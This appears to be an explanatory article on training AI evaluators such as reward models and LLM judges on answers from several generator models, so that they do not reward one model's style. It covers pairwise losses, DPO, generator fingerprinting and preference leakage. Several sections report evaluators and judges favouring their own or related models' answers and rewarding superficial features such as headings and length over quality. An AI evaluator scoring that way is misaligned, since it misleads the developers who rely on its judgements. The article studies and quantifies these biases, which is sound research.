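# Training AI evaluators on text from several language models to avoid favouring one model's style

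## What a trained evaluator is and where its training text comes from

An evaluator is a language model trained to score or compare texts, most of them written by other language models. It learns its standards from examples, usually AI-written answers marked better or worse. If one model wrote most of the better answers, the evaluator may reward that model's habits, such as its typical length, headings and tone, instead of quality. The usual remedy is to collect answers from several models. How much this can help depends on how the evaluator learns and which part of its training data the extra models change.

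### Why developers train evaluators

Evaluators can filter training data, pick the best of several candidate answers, and supply the reward when another model learns by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). People could do this work, but it would be slow and expensive. Human comparisons of older models' answers also lose their value as models improve (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Taught Evaluators*).

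A developer can also skip training and ask a strong commercial model which of two answers is better. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, objected that such models change versions outside the user's control, and that judging 1,000 test items for four model variants in four sizes could cost over $2,000 with GPT-4. Cost is still a problem. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of computer-operating agents, reports that judging its full test set once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. A reinforcement-learning run calls the evaluator millions of times.

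A small trained evaluator is cheap enough for that, and sometimes more accurate. On RewardBench 2, where the evaluator must usually pick the one right answer out of four, Malik and colleagues recorded 84.1 for a trained model with 8 billion parameters and 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Trained evaluators don't always do better, though. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluators with human votes using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Gemma 4 31B, an open model that the team prompted but didn't fine-tune, reached 0.17. Skywork-Critic-70B, fine-tuned for judging, reached 0.08 and cost about three times as much per verdict. The comparison covered only one fine-tuned judge and 100 English prompts, and the team's own hand annotation reached only 0.2. Still, it weakens any claim that training always improves accuracy. The case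 for training is strongest when the evaluator will be called millions of times or the criteria are unusual.

### One training example, from prompt to update

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) built the JudgeLM training set from 105,000 prompts. They collected answers from 11 open models, drew two at random for each prompt, and had GPT-4 score them. One prompt is a question about how many albums the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, a band that released two, would have produced if they had released two more. One answer was "4", and the other broke off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". GPT-4 gave the first answer 10 and the fragment 1, with a few sentences of explanation. BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, gave the correct answer 0 and the fragment 0.52, which helps explain why the field moved to language models to evaluate answers.

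In this example, the models that wrote the answers are called generators, and together they form the pool. The two answers and the verdict make a preference pair, with "4" as the chosen answer and the fragment as the rejected one. GPT-4 is called the teacher because it supplied the label and the written critique, though a critique is optional. The next step depends on the kind of evaluator.

A reward model outputs a number for each text. Developers usually make one by adding a final layer with a single output to an existing language model. It scores the prompt with "4", then the prompt with the fragment, and training minimises the pairwise loss, named after Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons:

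loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the gap between the scores into the probability that the chosen answer wins. Suppose the evaluator initially scores the fragment one point above "4". The probability that "4" wins is then 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The update adjusts the model's weights to raise the score of "4" relative to the fragment's. Once "4" leads by one point, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31, and the same pair produces a smaller update. Only the gap enters the formula, so anything that adds equally to both scores cancels out. The formula also doesn't include why the chosen answer is better, so using any cue that separates chosen from rejected answers will lower the loss, whether the cue is the correct number or a habit of the generator that wrote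 the answer.

*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a judge as a model that takes a question and two responses and writes a verdict, with an optional explanation. In the simplest recipe, the judge learns to reproduce a teacher model's judgement word by word. JudgeLM's training text puts GPT-4's scores before its reasons, while Prometheus puts the feedback before the score. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues applied the loss only to the judgement, so the two answers served purely as input. A judge trained this way learns which verdicts go with the generators' texts, but it learns to write like whoever wrote the judgements, not like the generators. Other recipes contrast correct judgements with incorrect ones, or use reinforcement learning on the verdict without a teacher's explanations.

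Both kinds have drawbacks. *CAMEL* (2026) describes reward models as efficient and stable but hard to interpret, and judges as more transparent but needing more computation the more they write. In *RRC* (2026), researchers trained a reward model and a judge on the same preference data, starting from the same small Llama model. The judge ranked answers significantly better, but using its verdict probabilities as the reward in reinforcement learning brought only marginal gains. Some systems combine the two approaches. The evaluator in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large open model, reasons in text before comparing an answer with a fixed reference, but it outputs a confidence score and is trained with a loss similar to the one above.

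### Direct preference optimization and its hidden reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, uses preference pairs to train a text-writing model without a separate reward model. The developer keeps one copy of the model frozen as a reference and trains another. Training raises the second copy's probability of writing the chosen answer rather than the rejected one, compared with the reference. Pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order affect training more.

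The reward is still there, in another form. The older method first fits a reward model and then trains the writer to earn a high reward, with a penalty, set by a constant β, for drifting from the reference. Mathematically, the best possible writer under that penalty is known: it gives each answer the reference's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

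r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π is the trained model and π_ref the reference. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels in the pairwise loss. What remains is the loss for a reward model, with the log-ratio standing in for the score. Anyone who holds both copies can therefore score any answer by asking how much more probable training has made it.

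Some of the most direct experiments on mixing generators train with DPO. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared preference data from a single pair of generators with data from many, using a version of DPO that divides the log-ratio by the answer's length. Since the loss has the same form as a reward model's, a misleading cue in the pairs should affect a DPO model much as it affects a reward model. But the paper mainly measured how well the trained models solved benchmark tasks, so its evidence about evaluators is indirect.

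### Three places where one model's style can enter

One model's style can enter the training data most obviously through the judged texts. Curci and colleagues separate the properties a model should learn to prefer, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, from those it should be indifferent to, such as formatting and length, which are style features. If the generator behind most chosen answers uses bullet points more often than the generator behind the rejected ones, bullet points predict the label. The evaluator then has a shortcut, meaning a cue that works in training without measuring quality.

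Labels and critiques reflect the preferences of the teacher, the model that wrote them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges trained on GPT-4's judgements favoured GPT-4's own answers beyond their merit. They call this teacher preference bias.

An evaluator's scores also depend on its base model, the language model from which it is trained. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, but the one based on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the one based on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The team then trained its own pairs of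 reward models with identical data and settings. In the run they tracked most closely, the gap narrowed early and levelled off about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even that many did not close the gap between models based on Alibaba's Qwen and either of the others. These tests show that the base model influences which values an evaluator favours in single words, but they only suggest that an evaluator might also favour prose from its base model's family.

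The choice of base model also affects how well a reward model works. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that replacing the popular Llama 3 base with the best model of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%. But Malik and colleagues found that a reward model used in reinforcement learning should share its lineage with the model it trains, or the results can degrade significantly.

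The early open judges relied heavily on GPT-4. For Prometheus, GPT-4 expanded 50 handwritten scoring guides into 1,000, then wrote 20,000 instructions and 100,000 responses with feedback and scores. JudgeLM took its answers from many models but its labels from GPT-4. *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that Auto-J did the same, adding GPT-4's judgements to public preference data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) notes that such judges matched GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 mostly on test sets built like their training sets. JudgeLM's agreement of over 90%, for example, was with GPT-4, and such a test can't reveal a preference that both models share.

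| Evaluator | Source of the judged answers | Source of labels and critiques | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, Kim and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 Chat |
| JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues | 11 open models, plus reference answers | GPT-4 | Vicuna |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, Wang and colleagues | Mixtral | Labels from the way the pairs were built; critiques from Mixtral, later from the evaluator itself | Llama 3 70B Instruct |

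The Self-Taught Evaluator was trained on pairs of answers that no one had to label. Mixtral, an open model, answered each prompt and then wrote a good answer to a slightly altered version of it. That second answer became the rejected answer to the original prompt. Because Mixtral wrote both answers, each pair is a same-generator pair.

Mixing generators changes only the source of the judged answers. JudgeLM used answers from 11 models, but one teacher model still produced every label. Models with different names can also be related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model linked to it by inheritance, or from another model in its family.

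### What "neutral" and "robust" mean

An evaluator is neutral if it makes the same errors for every generator on texts of equal quality. It need not give every generator the same average score. Suppose generators A and B each answer 100 arithmetic problems, and A gets 80 right while B gets 60. An evaluator that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one is neutral, though it gives A an average of 0.80 and B an average of 0.60. A second evaluator also accepts every right answer, but it accepts 20 of B's 40 wrong answers and none of A's 20. It gives both generators an average of 0.80 and is biased towards B. Checking for neutrality therefore requires comparing the generators' scores separately on right answers and on wrong ones.

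*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models that judged their own answers to problems with checkable solutions, and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When the largest Qwen2.5 model picked its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such choices show favouritism by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, judges picked the substitute often enough to account for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Most of the apparent favouritism came from judges being unsure about questions they could not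 solve.

Neutrality is harder to define for the many prompts that have no single right answer. RewardBench 2 includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", for which a good evaluator scores "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer. If model A tends to reply with one word and model B with a full sentence and bold type, a neutral evaluator's small score differences between correct replies should not consistently favour B.

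A robust evaluator stays accurate on text from held-out generators, which are those excluded from its training data, and on text whose style has changed but whose content has not. In the arithmetic example, one would test robustness by adding answers from a held-out generator C and removing the headings and bold type from B's answers. The evaluator should still accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. A neutral evaluator is not necessarily robust. One that judges at random is neutral but inaccurate, and one that treats A and B alike because it was trained on both may still misjudge C.

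## How an evaluator comes to reward one generator's style

An evaluator compares answers without being told who wrote them. For it to favour one generator, two conditions must hold, and both are easy to meet. The evaluator must detect that generator's habits in the text, and those habits must correlate with the labels in its training data.

### Recognising the generator from its text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier was a language model adapted to turn texts into lists of numbers, which the team fine-tuned to identify which of the five models wrote an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. As a control, the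 team had a classifier try to tell apart answers from a single Llama model under different sampling settings. It did barely better than chance, so the classifiers respond to differences between models rather than to differences in sampling.

To find out where the traces lie, the team altered the texts in various ways and trained the classifier again each time.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy on five models (guessing gives 20%) |
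|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument but lowers the classifier's accuracy by only six points. Most of the signal therefore lies in which words a model uses and how often. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other four models, and ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall". Formatting alone is a strong cue, but removing it does little to hide which model wrote the text. Asking a set of four open models for plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

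Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, separated the cues more finely, using one model from each of eight families and a simple linear classifier. The classifier identified the model 52% of the time from length, layout and punctuation alone, 80% from word choice alone, and 81% from all the cues together, compared with 12.5% by chance. After the team paraphrased every answer and removed its formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy fell to 23% using length and layout, but was still 56% using all the cues. The classifier doesn't depend on any single habit, because it adds up thousands of small differences in frequency, and an evaluator can do the same.

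Some of these differences concern what a model mentions, which is harder to call style. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had several models describe the same images. A classifier identified which model wrote a caption more than 99% of the time, whether or not the words were shuffled. When the team reduced the captions to keywords, the classifier was still 93% accurate on three models. One model focused on lighting and another on camera angle. A reader might reasonably prefer one of these choices for a given purpose, so style isn't always clearly separate from quality.

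By late 2026, recognition no longer needed a specially trained classifier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They asked leading models who had written each text, without listing candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from the other eight labs, and it almost never named the exact model if that model was recent. If an evaluator's base model already links certain habits to a certain lab, preference training only has to teach the evaluator to score those habits higher or lower. The evidence is weaker for the open models that developers usually fine-tune. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model asked, named the right lab 11% of the time.

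Training on another model's output can also pass on that model's habits. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%). Desai and colleagues found that the three best recognisers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. That fits Anthropic's reports that the labs behind both models had trained on Claude's output. An evaluator that rewards Claude's habits would probably reward those models too.

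The same may hold for a generator that the evaluator has never seen. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) found that detectors built on counts of words and parts of speech worked well on new subjects, but missed many more texts when a new model had written them. The detectors had learned the habits of particular models rather than a general mark of machine writing. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of training and then tested their classifier on Grok's answers, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Neither team scored texts for quality, but the results suggest that an evaluator that favours one generator's style will treat a new generator's texts according to which familiar generator's texts they resemble.

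### One fixed pair of generators

Recognising which generator wrote an answer does harm only when the generator predicts the label. The clearest example is when a developer uses two generators, a strong one and a weak one, and always marks the strong one's answer as chosen. Curci and colleagues worked out how well a single style feature predicts the label in this case.

Take a feature that a text either has or lacks, such as containing at least one heading. Let p be the share of a generator's texts that have it, averaged over all prompts. Now imagine a guesser who sees only the headings. If one answer in the pair has a heading and the other doesn't, the guesser picks the one with the heading as the chosen answer. If both have one or neither does, the guesser tosses a coin. The guesser's accuracy is

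accuracy = P(only the chosen answer has a heading) + ½ P(both or neither have one)

Call the first probability a, and let b be the probability that only the rejected answer has a heading. Both or neither have one in the remaining 1 − a − b of the pairs, so

accuracy = a + ½(1 − a − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

It remains to express a − b through the generators' habits. Let c be the share of pairs in which both answers have headings. The generator of the chosen answers uses headings at a rate of a + c, and the generator of the rejected answers at a rate of b + c. Subtracting one from the other removes c and leaves a − b. Hence

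accuracy = ½ + ½ |p(chosen) − p(rejected)|

The absolute value bars discard the minus sign because a guesser does just as well with the opposite rule. If headings are more common in the rejected answers, the guesser should pick the answer without one.

This is the first of two propositions in the paper. Curci and colleagues prove it by multiplying probabilities, assuming that the two generators write independently once the prompt is fixed. The derivation above shows that the result holds more widely, because c drops out. The formula stays the same even if both generators use headings on the same kinds of prompt. It does require that one generator wrote every chosen answer and the other wrote every rejected one.

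Suppose headings appear in 80% of generator A's texts and 30% of generator B's, and A always wrote the chosen answer. The formula gives an accuracy of ½ + ½ × 0.5, or 75%. Counting the pairs gives the same result. If the two generators use headings independently, only A's answer has a heading in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only B's does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. A coin flip is right for half of the other 38%, so the total is 56 + 19 = 75%.

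The formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so a dataset a hundred times larger would contain the same shortcut. It doesn't depend on answer quality either. Even if A's answer is better in every pair and every label is correct, headings will still predict the label three times out of four.

Real pairs of generators can differ even more. Curci and colleagues had pairs of models from the same family answer the prompts of a public preference dataset, and used the larger model's answer as the chosen one. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of answer pairs from two Qwen3 models and 87% from two Gemma 2 models. For two pairs of OLMo 2 models, it was longer in only 48% and 44%, so length was almost useless for identifying the chosen answer. Formatting also distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones. For two pairs of models, one of them an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length,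 they recorded 11 formatting features of each answer to grade-school mathematics problems, such as bold text and hash marks before the result, and fitted a simple classifier to them. The classifier ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for the other.

### From a predictive feature to a reward

The pairwise loss trains an evaluator to give points for a feature that predicts the label. Suppose an evaluator scored answers only on whether they had a heading, adding w points if they did. The bonus would make no difference when both answers had headings or neither did, so w would depend only on the other 62 of every 100 pairs in the example. The chosen answer has the heading in 56 of these and the rejected answer has it in 6. The loss is lowest when the evaluator's predicted probability that the answer with the heading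 was chosen matches this proportion, σ(w) = 56/62, which gives w = ln(56/6), or about 2.2 points. A one-point lead means a 73% probability of winning, so 2.2 points is a large reward for a heading.

An actual evaluator also sees the content and could rely on that instead. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses this case mathematically. It assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features, some of which determine an answer's true quality while others only correlate with the labels. Under that assumption, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and rejected answers. The same is true of a reward model when training changes only its final layer.

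At the start of training the model is nearly indifferent, and each pair pushes every weight in the direction of the chosen answer's lead on that feature. If chosen answers have more headings on average, the weight on headings starts to grow with the first update. It might shrink again later, once the model has learned to read quality, so Moya and colleagues also worked out where the weights settle. With one quality feature and one style feature, their solution for the style weight reduces to

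w_s = (2/β) × (C_qq m_s − C_qs m_q) / (C_qq C_ss − C_qs²)

Here m_q and m_s are the chosen answer's average lead in quality and in style, C_qq and C_ss are the averages of the squared leads, C_qs is the average product of the two leads, and β is DPO's constant. The formula is an approximation for small score gaps. Its numerator can produce a style weight in two ways. The first is the average style gap m_s, which for headings is p(chosen) − p(rejected), the quantity in the formula for the fixed pair. Moya and colleagues call this mean bias. The second is a correlation between style and quality, which enters through C_qs and can have an effect even when the average gap is zero. The style weight doesn't return to zero unless the two effects cancel.

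Moya and colleagues split the model's error on new texts into a part that shrinks with more training pairs and a part that comes from the change in style, which more data of the same kind won't remove. In a plain-language post about the work, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, they describe a test on neural networks in which they reversed the link between the misleading features and the right answer. Accuracy fell to around 25%, and training on more data did not reduce the weight on those features. The post also illustrates an experiment in which a small Llama model chose between two hotels. Features such as the street number were correlated with real merits such as the rating, and the model chose badly once that correlation disappeared or reversed.

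These tests used artificial correlations, but Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the effect in real preference data. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The team then rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and compared the evaluators' choices with people's. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with human preferences.

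The training data was most imbalanced on lists, but people liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those comparisons. On jargon, where the training data was almost balanced (54.4%), they disagreed with it on more than half. It is uncertain how much of that bias came from the slight imbalance, because the evaluators' base models may already have been biased towards technical language. The labels were also human choices, and the team did not sort the answers by generator.

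### Drawing both answers from a pool

The fixed pair is harmful because one generator always wins. In their second proposition, Curci and colleagues let the winner vary. For each prompt, the developer draws two generators from a pool, and a judge or some other criterion determines which answer is better. They assume this decision depends only on quality, not on style features.

Each pair of answers now has its own gap, which is the heading rate of the generator that wrote the chosen answer minus the heading rate of the one that wrote the rejected answer. The guesser still follows one rule for the whole dataset, and so gains on pairs where the gap is positive and loses on pairs where it is negative. The gaps therefore have to be averaged with their signs:

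accuracy = ½ + ½ |average of (p(writer of chosen) − p(writer of rejected))|

This follows from the earlier derivation. The quantity a − b is a difference between two shares of the dataset, and a share of the whole is the average of the shares in its parts. The absolute value comes after the averaging. Taking it first would give 75% for every mixture of A and B, which would lead to the wrong conclusion that mixing has no effect.

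If A writes the chosen answer in 60% of pairs and B in the other 40%, the average gap is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and headings predict the label 55% of the time instead of 75%. For the evaluator that sees only headings, the best bonus drops from 2.2 points to 0.33. If A and B win equally often, the gap and the bonus are both zero.

The calculation assumes that A's winning answers contain headings as often as A's answers in general. This assumption can fail if the judge favours headings, or if A uses them mainly when its answer is well organised. In either case, A's answers with headings win more often than its others, and the chosen texts contain more headings than the formula predicts. Curci and colleagues therefore state that the ideal result of 50% holds only if the style feature is uncorrelated with quality across the pool.

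The prompts for the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs came from a public dataset, which gives some idea of the effect of pooling answers from many models. A language model ranked the dataset's answers, and the chosen answer was longer in 55% of its pairs, compared with 82% to 87% of the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs. The five points above an even split could reflect the judge's preference for longer answers or a real advantage of those answers, and the percentage alone isn't enough to separate the two.

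### Gaps that cancel only on average

An average over the whole dataset can hide a strong shortcut. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics problems, half ask for essays, and one generator wrote all the chosen answers. That generator uses headings in 70% of its mathematical solutions, compared with 30% for the other generator, a gap of +0.4. In essays, it uses them in 20% of its texts, compared with 60% for the other, a gap of −0.4. Overall, both generators use headings in 45% of their texts, so the average gap is zero, and a single rule about headings applied to every prompt would pick the chosen answer half the time.

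But the evaluator also reads the prompt, so it can learn to favour headings in mathematics and mark them down in essays. Each rule is right ½ + ½ × 0.4 = 70% of the time. Curci and colleagues prove this as a corollary by applying the calculation for the fixed pair to a subset of the prompts. This works for any subset the evaluator can recognise, whether by subject, language or question length. Their examples are the box that some models draw around a final mathematical result and the hash marks that others put before it. These marks are so rare outside mathematics that they would barely show up in a count over all prompts.

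The same thing can happen with a pool. A developer who finds that A is better at mathematics and B at essays might let A write all the chosen mathematics answers and B all the chosen essays. This creates a fixed pair within each subject, even though the dataset looks balanced because each generator supplies half of the chosen texts. Pooling weakens the shortcut only to the extent that each generator supplies both chosen and rejected answers for each kind of prompt.

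### What an evaluator can still exploit after pooling

The formula for the pool also works when the feature is authorship itself. The feature "A wrote this text" is true of all of A's texts and none of B's, so the gap between the generators is 1, the largest possible. If A wrote the chosen answer in 60% of pairs, authorship predicts the label 60% of the time, and if A always wrote it, 100% of the time. This percentage is the source-only accuracy, which is how often one can guess the label correctly knowing only which generator wrote each text.

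Guesses based on headings were right just 55% of the time in the 60/40 mixture because headings are an unreliable sign of who wrote a text. If an evaluator can combine many cues and recognise both A's and B's texts 97% of the time, about as well as the classifier that Sun and colleagues trained, the gap is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, and its guesses are right 59.4% of the time. Deleting every heading from the dataset would hardly change that accuracy. As long as A wrote more of the chosen answers than B, training will reinforce a preference for A's overall style.

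Siding with one generator is only slightly more accurate than guessing, but that small advantage can determine how an evaluator handles difficult pairs. Suppose it can judge only 50 of 100 correctly labelled pairs on their merits. In the other 50, A wrote the better answer 30 times and B 20 times. If the evaluator guesses at random on these, it makes about 25 errors, rejecting about half of A's better answers and half of B's. If it always chooses A, it makes only 20 errors, all on pairs in which B wrote the better answer. Training will therefore favour always choosing A on these pairs, which makes the evaluator biased even though every label is correct.

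Adding more generators doesn't necessarily lower the source-only accuracy. For one of their datasets, Curci and colleagues sorted nine generators into three tiers by benchmark results and always took the chosen answer from the higher tier. Knowing which model wrote each answer therefore reveals the label, so the source-only accuracy is 100%, the same as with a single fixed pair. The extra generators did make each habit a less reliable cue, because a middle-tier model wrote chosen answers in some pairs and rejected ones in others, and models within a tier don't all write alike. To exploit the ranking, an evaluator would have to learn to recognise many more models, which is harder but far from impossible, given how well classifiers do it.

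Source-only accuracy measures how much an evaluator could gain by judging the generator instead of the text. A figure above 50% does not prove that the evaluator is biased, because better generators should win more often. Only a test of the evaluator's scores can show whether it is judging the generator.

Features that correlate with quality across the whole pool of generators are a separate difficulty. Suppose the stronger generators use headings in 70% of their texts and the weaker ones in 40%, and that each pair contains one text from each group, with the stronger generator's text winning 80% of the time. The average gap in heading use between winning and losing texts is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18, so headings predict the label 59% of the time. Adding ten strong generators and ten weak ones with the same habits would not change that figure. Curci and colleagues give length as the likely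 example, since stronger models may write longer answers on average. They describe this as a property of existing models that sampling them differently won't obviously fix, and they leave a full analysis to later work.

Even carefully made datasets contain such features. *UNMASK* (2026), an automated search for shortcuts, found several in RewardBench 2. Markdown headers helped predict the label in the part that tests factual accuracy, and length did so even in the part built from questions with many equally good answers.

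Matching the averages does not remove the second route in Moya and colleagues' formula, which they call correlation leakage. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen answer is better by three points of quality and is the only one with a heading. In the other half, the chosen answer is better by one point, and only the rejected answer has a heading. Headings are equally common in chosen and rejected answers, so they predict the label no better than chance. In the formula, m_s is 0, m_q is 2, C_qq is 5, and C_ss and C_qs are both 1. This gives a style weight of −1/β and, from the corresponding equation for quality, a quality weight of +1/β.

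The evaluator subtracts as much for a heading as it adds for a point of quality, because the approximate loss pulls every chosen answer towards the same lead. A penalty on headings reduces the lead where the difference in quality is large and increases it where the difference is small. With β set to 1, the chosen answer leads by 3 − 1 = 2 in the first half of the pairs and by 1 + 1 = 2 in the second. Given two equally good answers, this evaluator would mark down the one from whichever generator uses more headings, even though a check of the average heading rates in its training data would have found no problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method that adds reversed pairs until the average style gap is zero, has the same limitation, because cancelling the average gap does not remove the leakage when facts and style are correlated across pairs.

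## Choosing the generators and pairing their texts

A developer building a mixed training set must decide which generators to include and how many, how much text to take from each, and which answers to pair. Published pools range from five models to thirty. The number matters less than it seems, because related models write alike and because the pairing of answers determines how well authorship predicts the label.

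### Pools that developers have used

The Russian-language benchmark POLLUX comes with two trained judges. For *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) paid experts to score the benchmark's answers, which took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316. Doing the same for training data would have doubled the cost, so they trained the judges on synthetic text. Fifteen open models answered 26,000 prompts in equal shares, and DeepSeek-R1 scored the answers and explained each score. On tasks and criteria left out of training, the larger judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.627 with the experts', close to DeepSeek-R1's 0.647. Martynov and colleagues say they used diverse training data to protect against biases such as a preference for long answers, but they leave open whether it worked, because their main results include no judge trained on one generator's answers for comparison.

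For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt side by side. To form a pair, according to Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the pipeline draws four answers at random from the pool, takes the highest-scoring one as chosen, and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback beat the open reward models of the time by over 6.3% in accuracy on average. Those models were trained on different datasets, so the result doesn't show what the mixture of generators contributed.

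NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how several models from a pool of the company's intermediate models answered each prompt, to make the responses diverse. To make harder examples, the team also paired answers that its best model had written to the same prompt. The team used this data to train the assistant, but trained the evaluator, the Nemotron reward model, on 10,000 examples that people had annotated. The report doesn't compare the pool with a single generator.

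Melikidze and colleagues used the largest of these pools, 30 open models from 12 families, to get a broad range of content and quality. They also came closest to comparing such a pool with a narrow source. They trained reward models from the same base model and prompts, but on pairs selected in different ways, and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the base model scored 0.290. Pairs in which Qwen3 32B's response was always preferred to that of the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B raised the score by 0.100, while random pairs from the pool raised it by 0.278. The team treats differences of 0.02 or more as significant.

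The gap is large, but the datasets differed in three ways. The narrow dataset had two generators instead of thirty, both came from one family, and no judge checked that the larger model's answer was better. RewardBench 2 also measures accuracy, so a higher score doesn't show that the evaluator treats generators alike.

### Why related models count for less

A long list of models can contain few distinct styles. Desai and colleagues found that leading models usually mistake Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Claude, so a pool of those three would have largely one style.

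*Preference Leakage* measures how such relatedness between models affects scores. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small model, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned copies against one another on two public sets of questions. Although the experiment used ready-made judges and didn't train evaluators, it shows how much style passes from one model to another and how strongly judges respond to it.

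The study's preference leakage score measures how much more often each judge chooses the student trained on its own answers, relative to the average for both judges. GPT-4o chose the student trained on GPT-4o's answers 55.1% of the time, while Gemini chose that student 36.8% of the time. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini chose the student trained on Gemini's answers 63.2% of the time, while GPT-4o chose that student 44.9% of the time, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average for that student. The preference leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

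One student's wins are the other's losses, so both halves of the score come from the same 18.3-point disagreement. The score shows that the judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is at fault. To find out, the team had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Gemini was the most biased judge relative to their verdicts, and Llama was the least.

The team then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training data:

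| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

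A model trained on another model's output was almost as close to that model as the model was to itself, while an older model from the same company had little in common with it. A model's training data is therefore a more informative guide than its developer when choosing generators. But all the figures in the table come from one pairing, GPT-4o with Gemini. For GPT-4o with Llama, the score was −0.1% even when each judge had written its own student's data. For Llama with Gemini, it was 16.4%. A larger student model produced the same pattern, so the strength of the effect depends heavily on the models involved.

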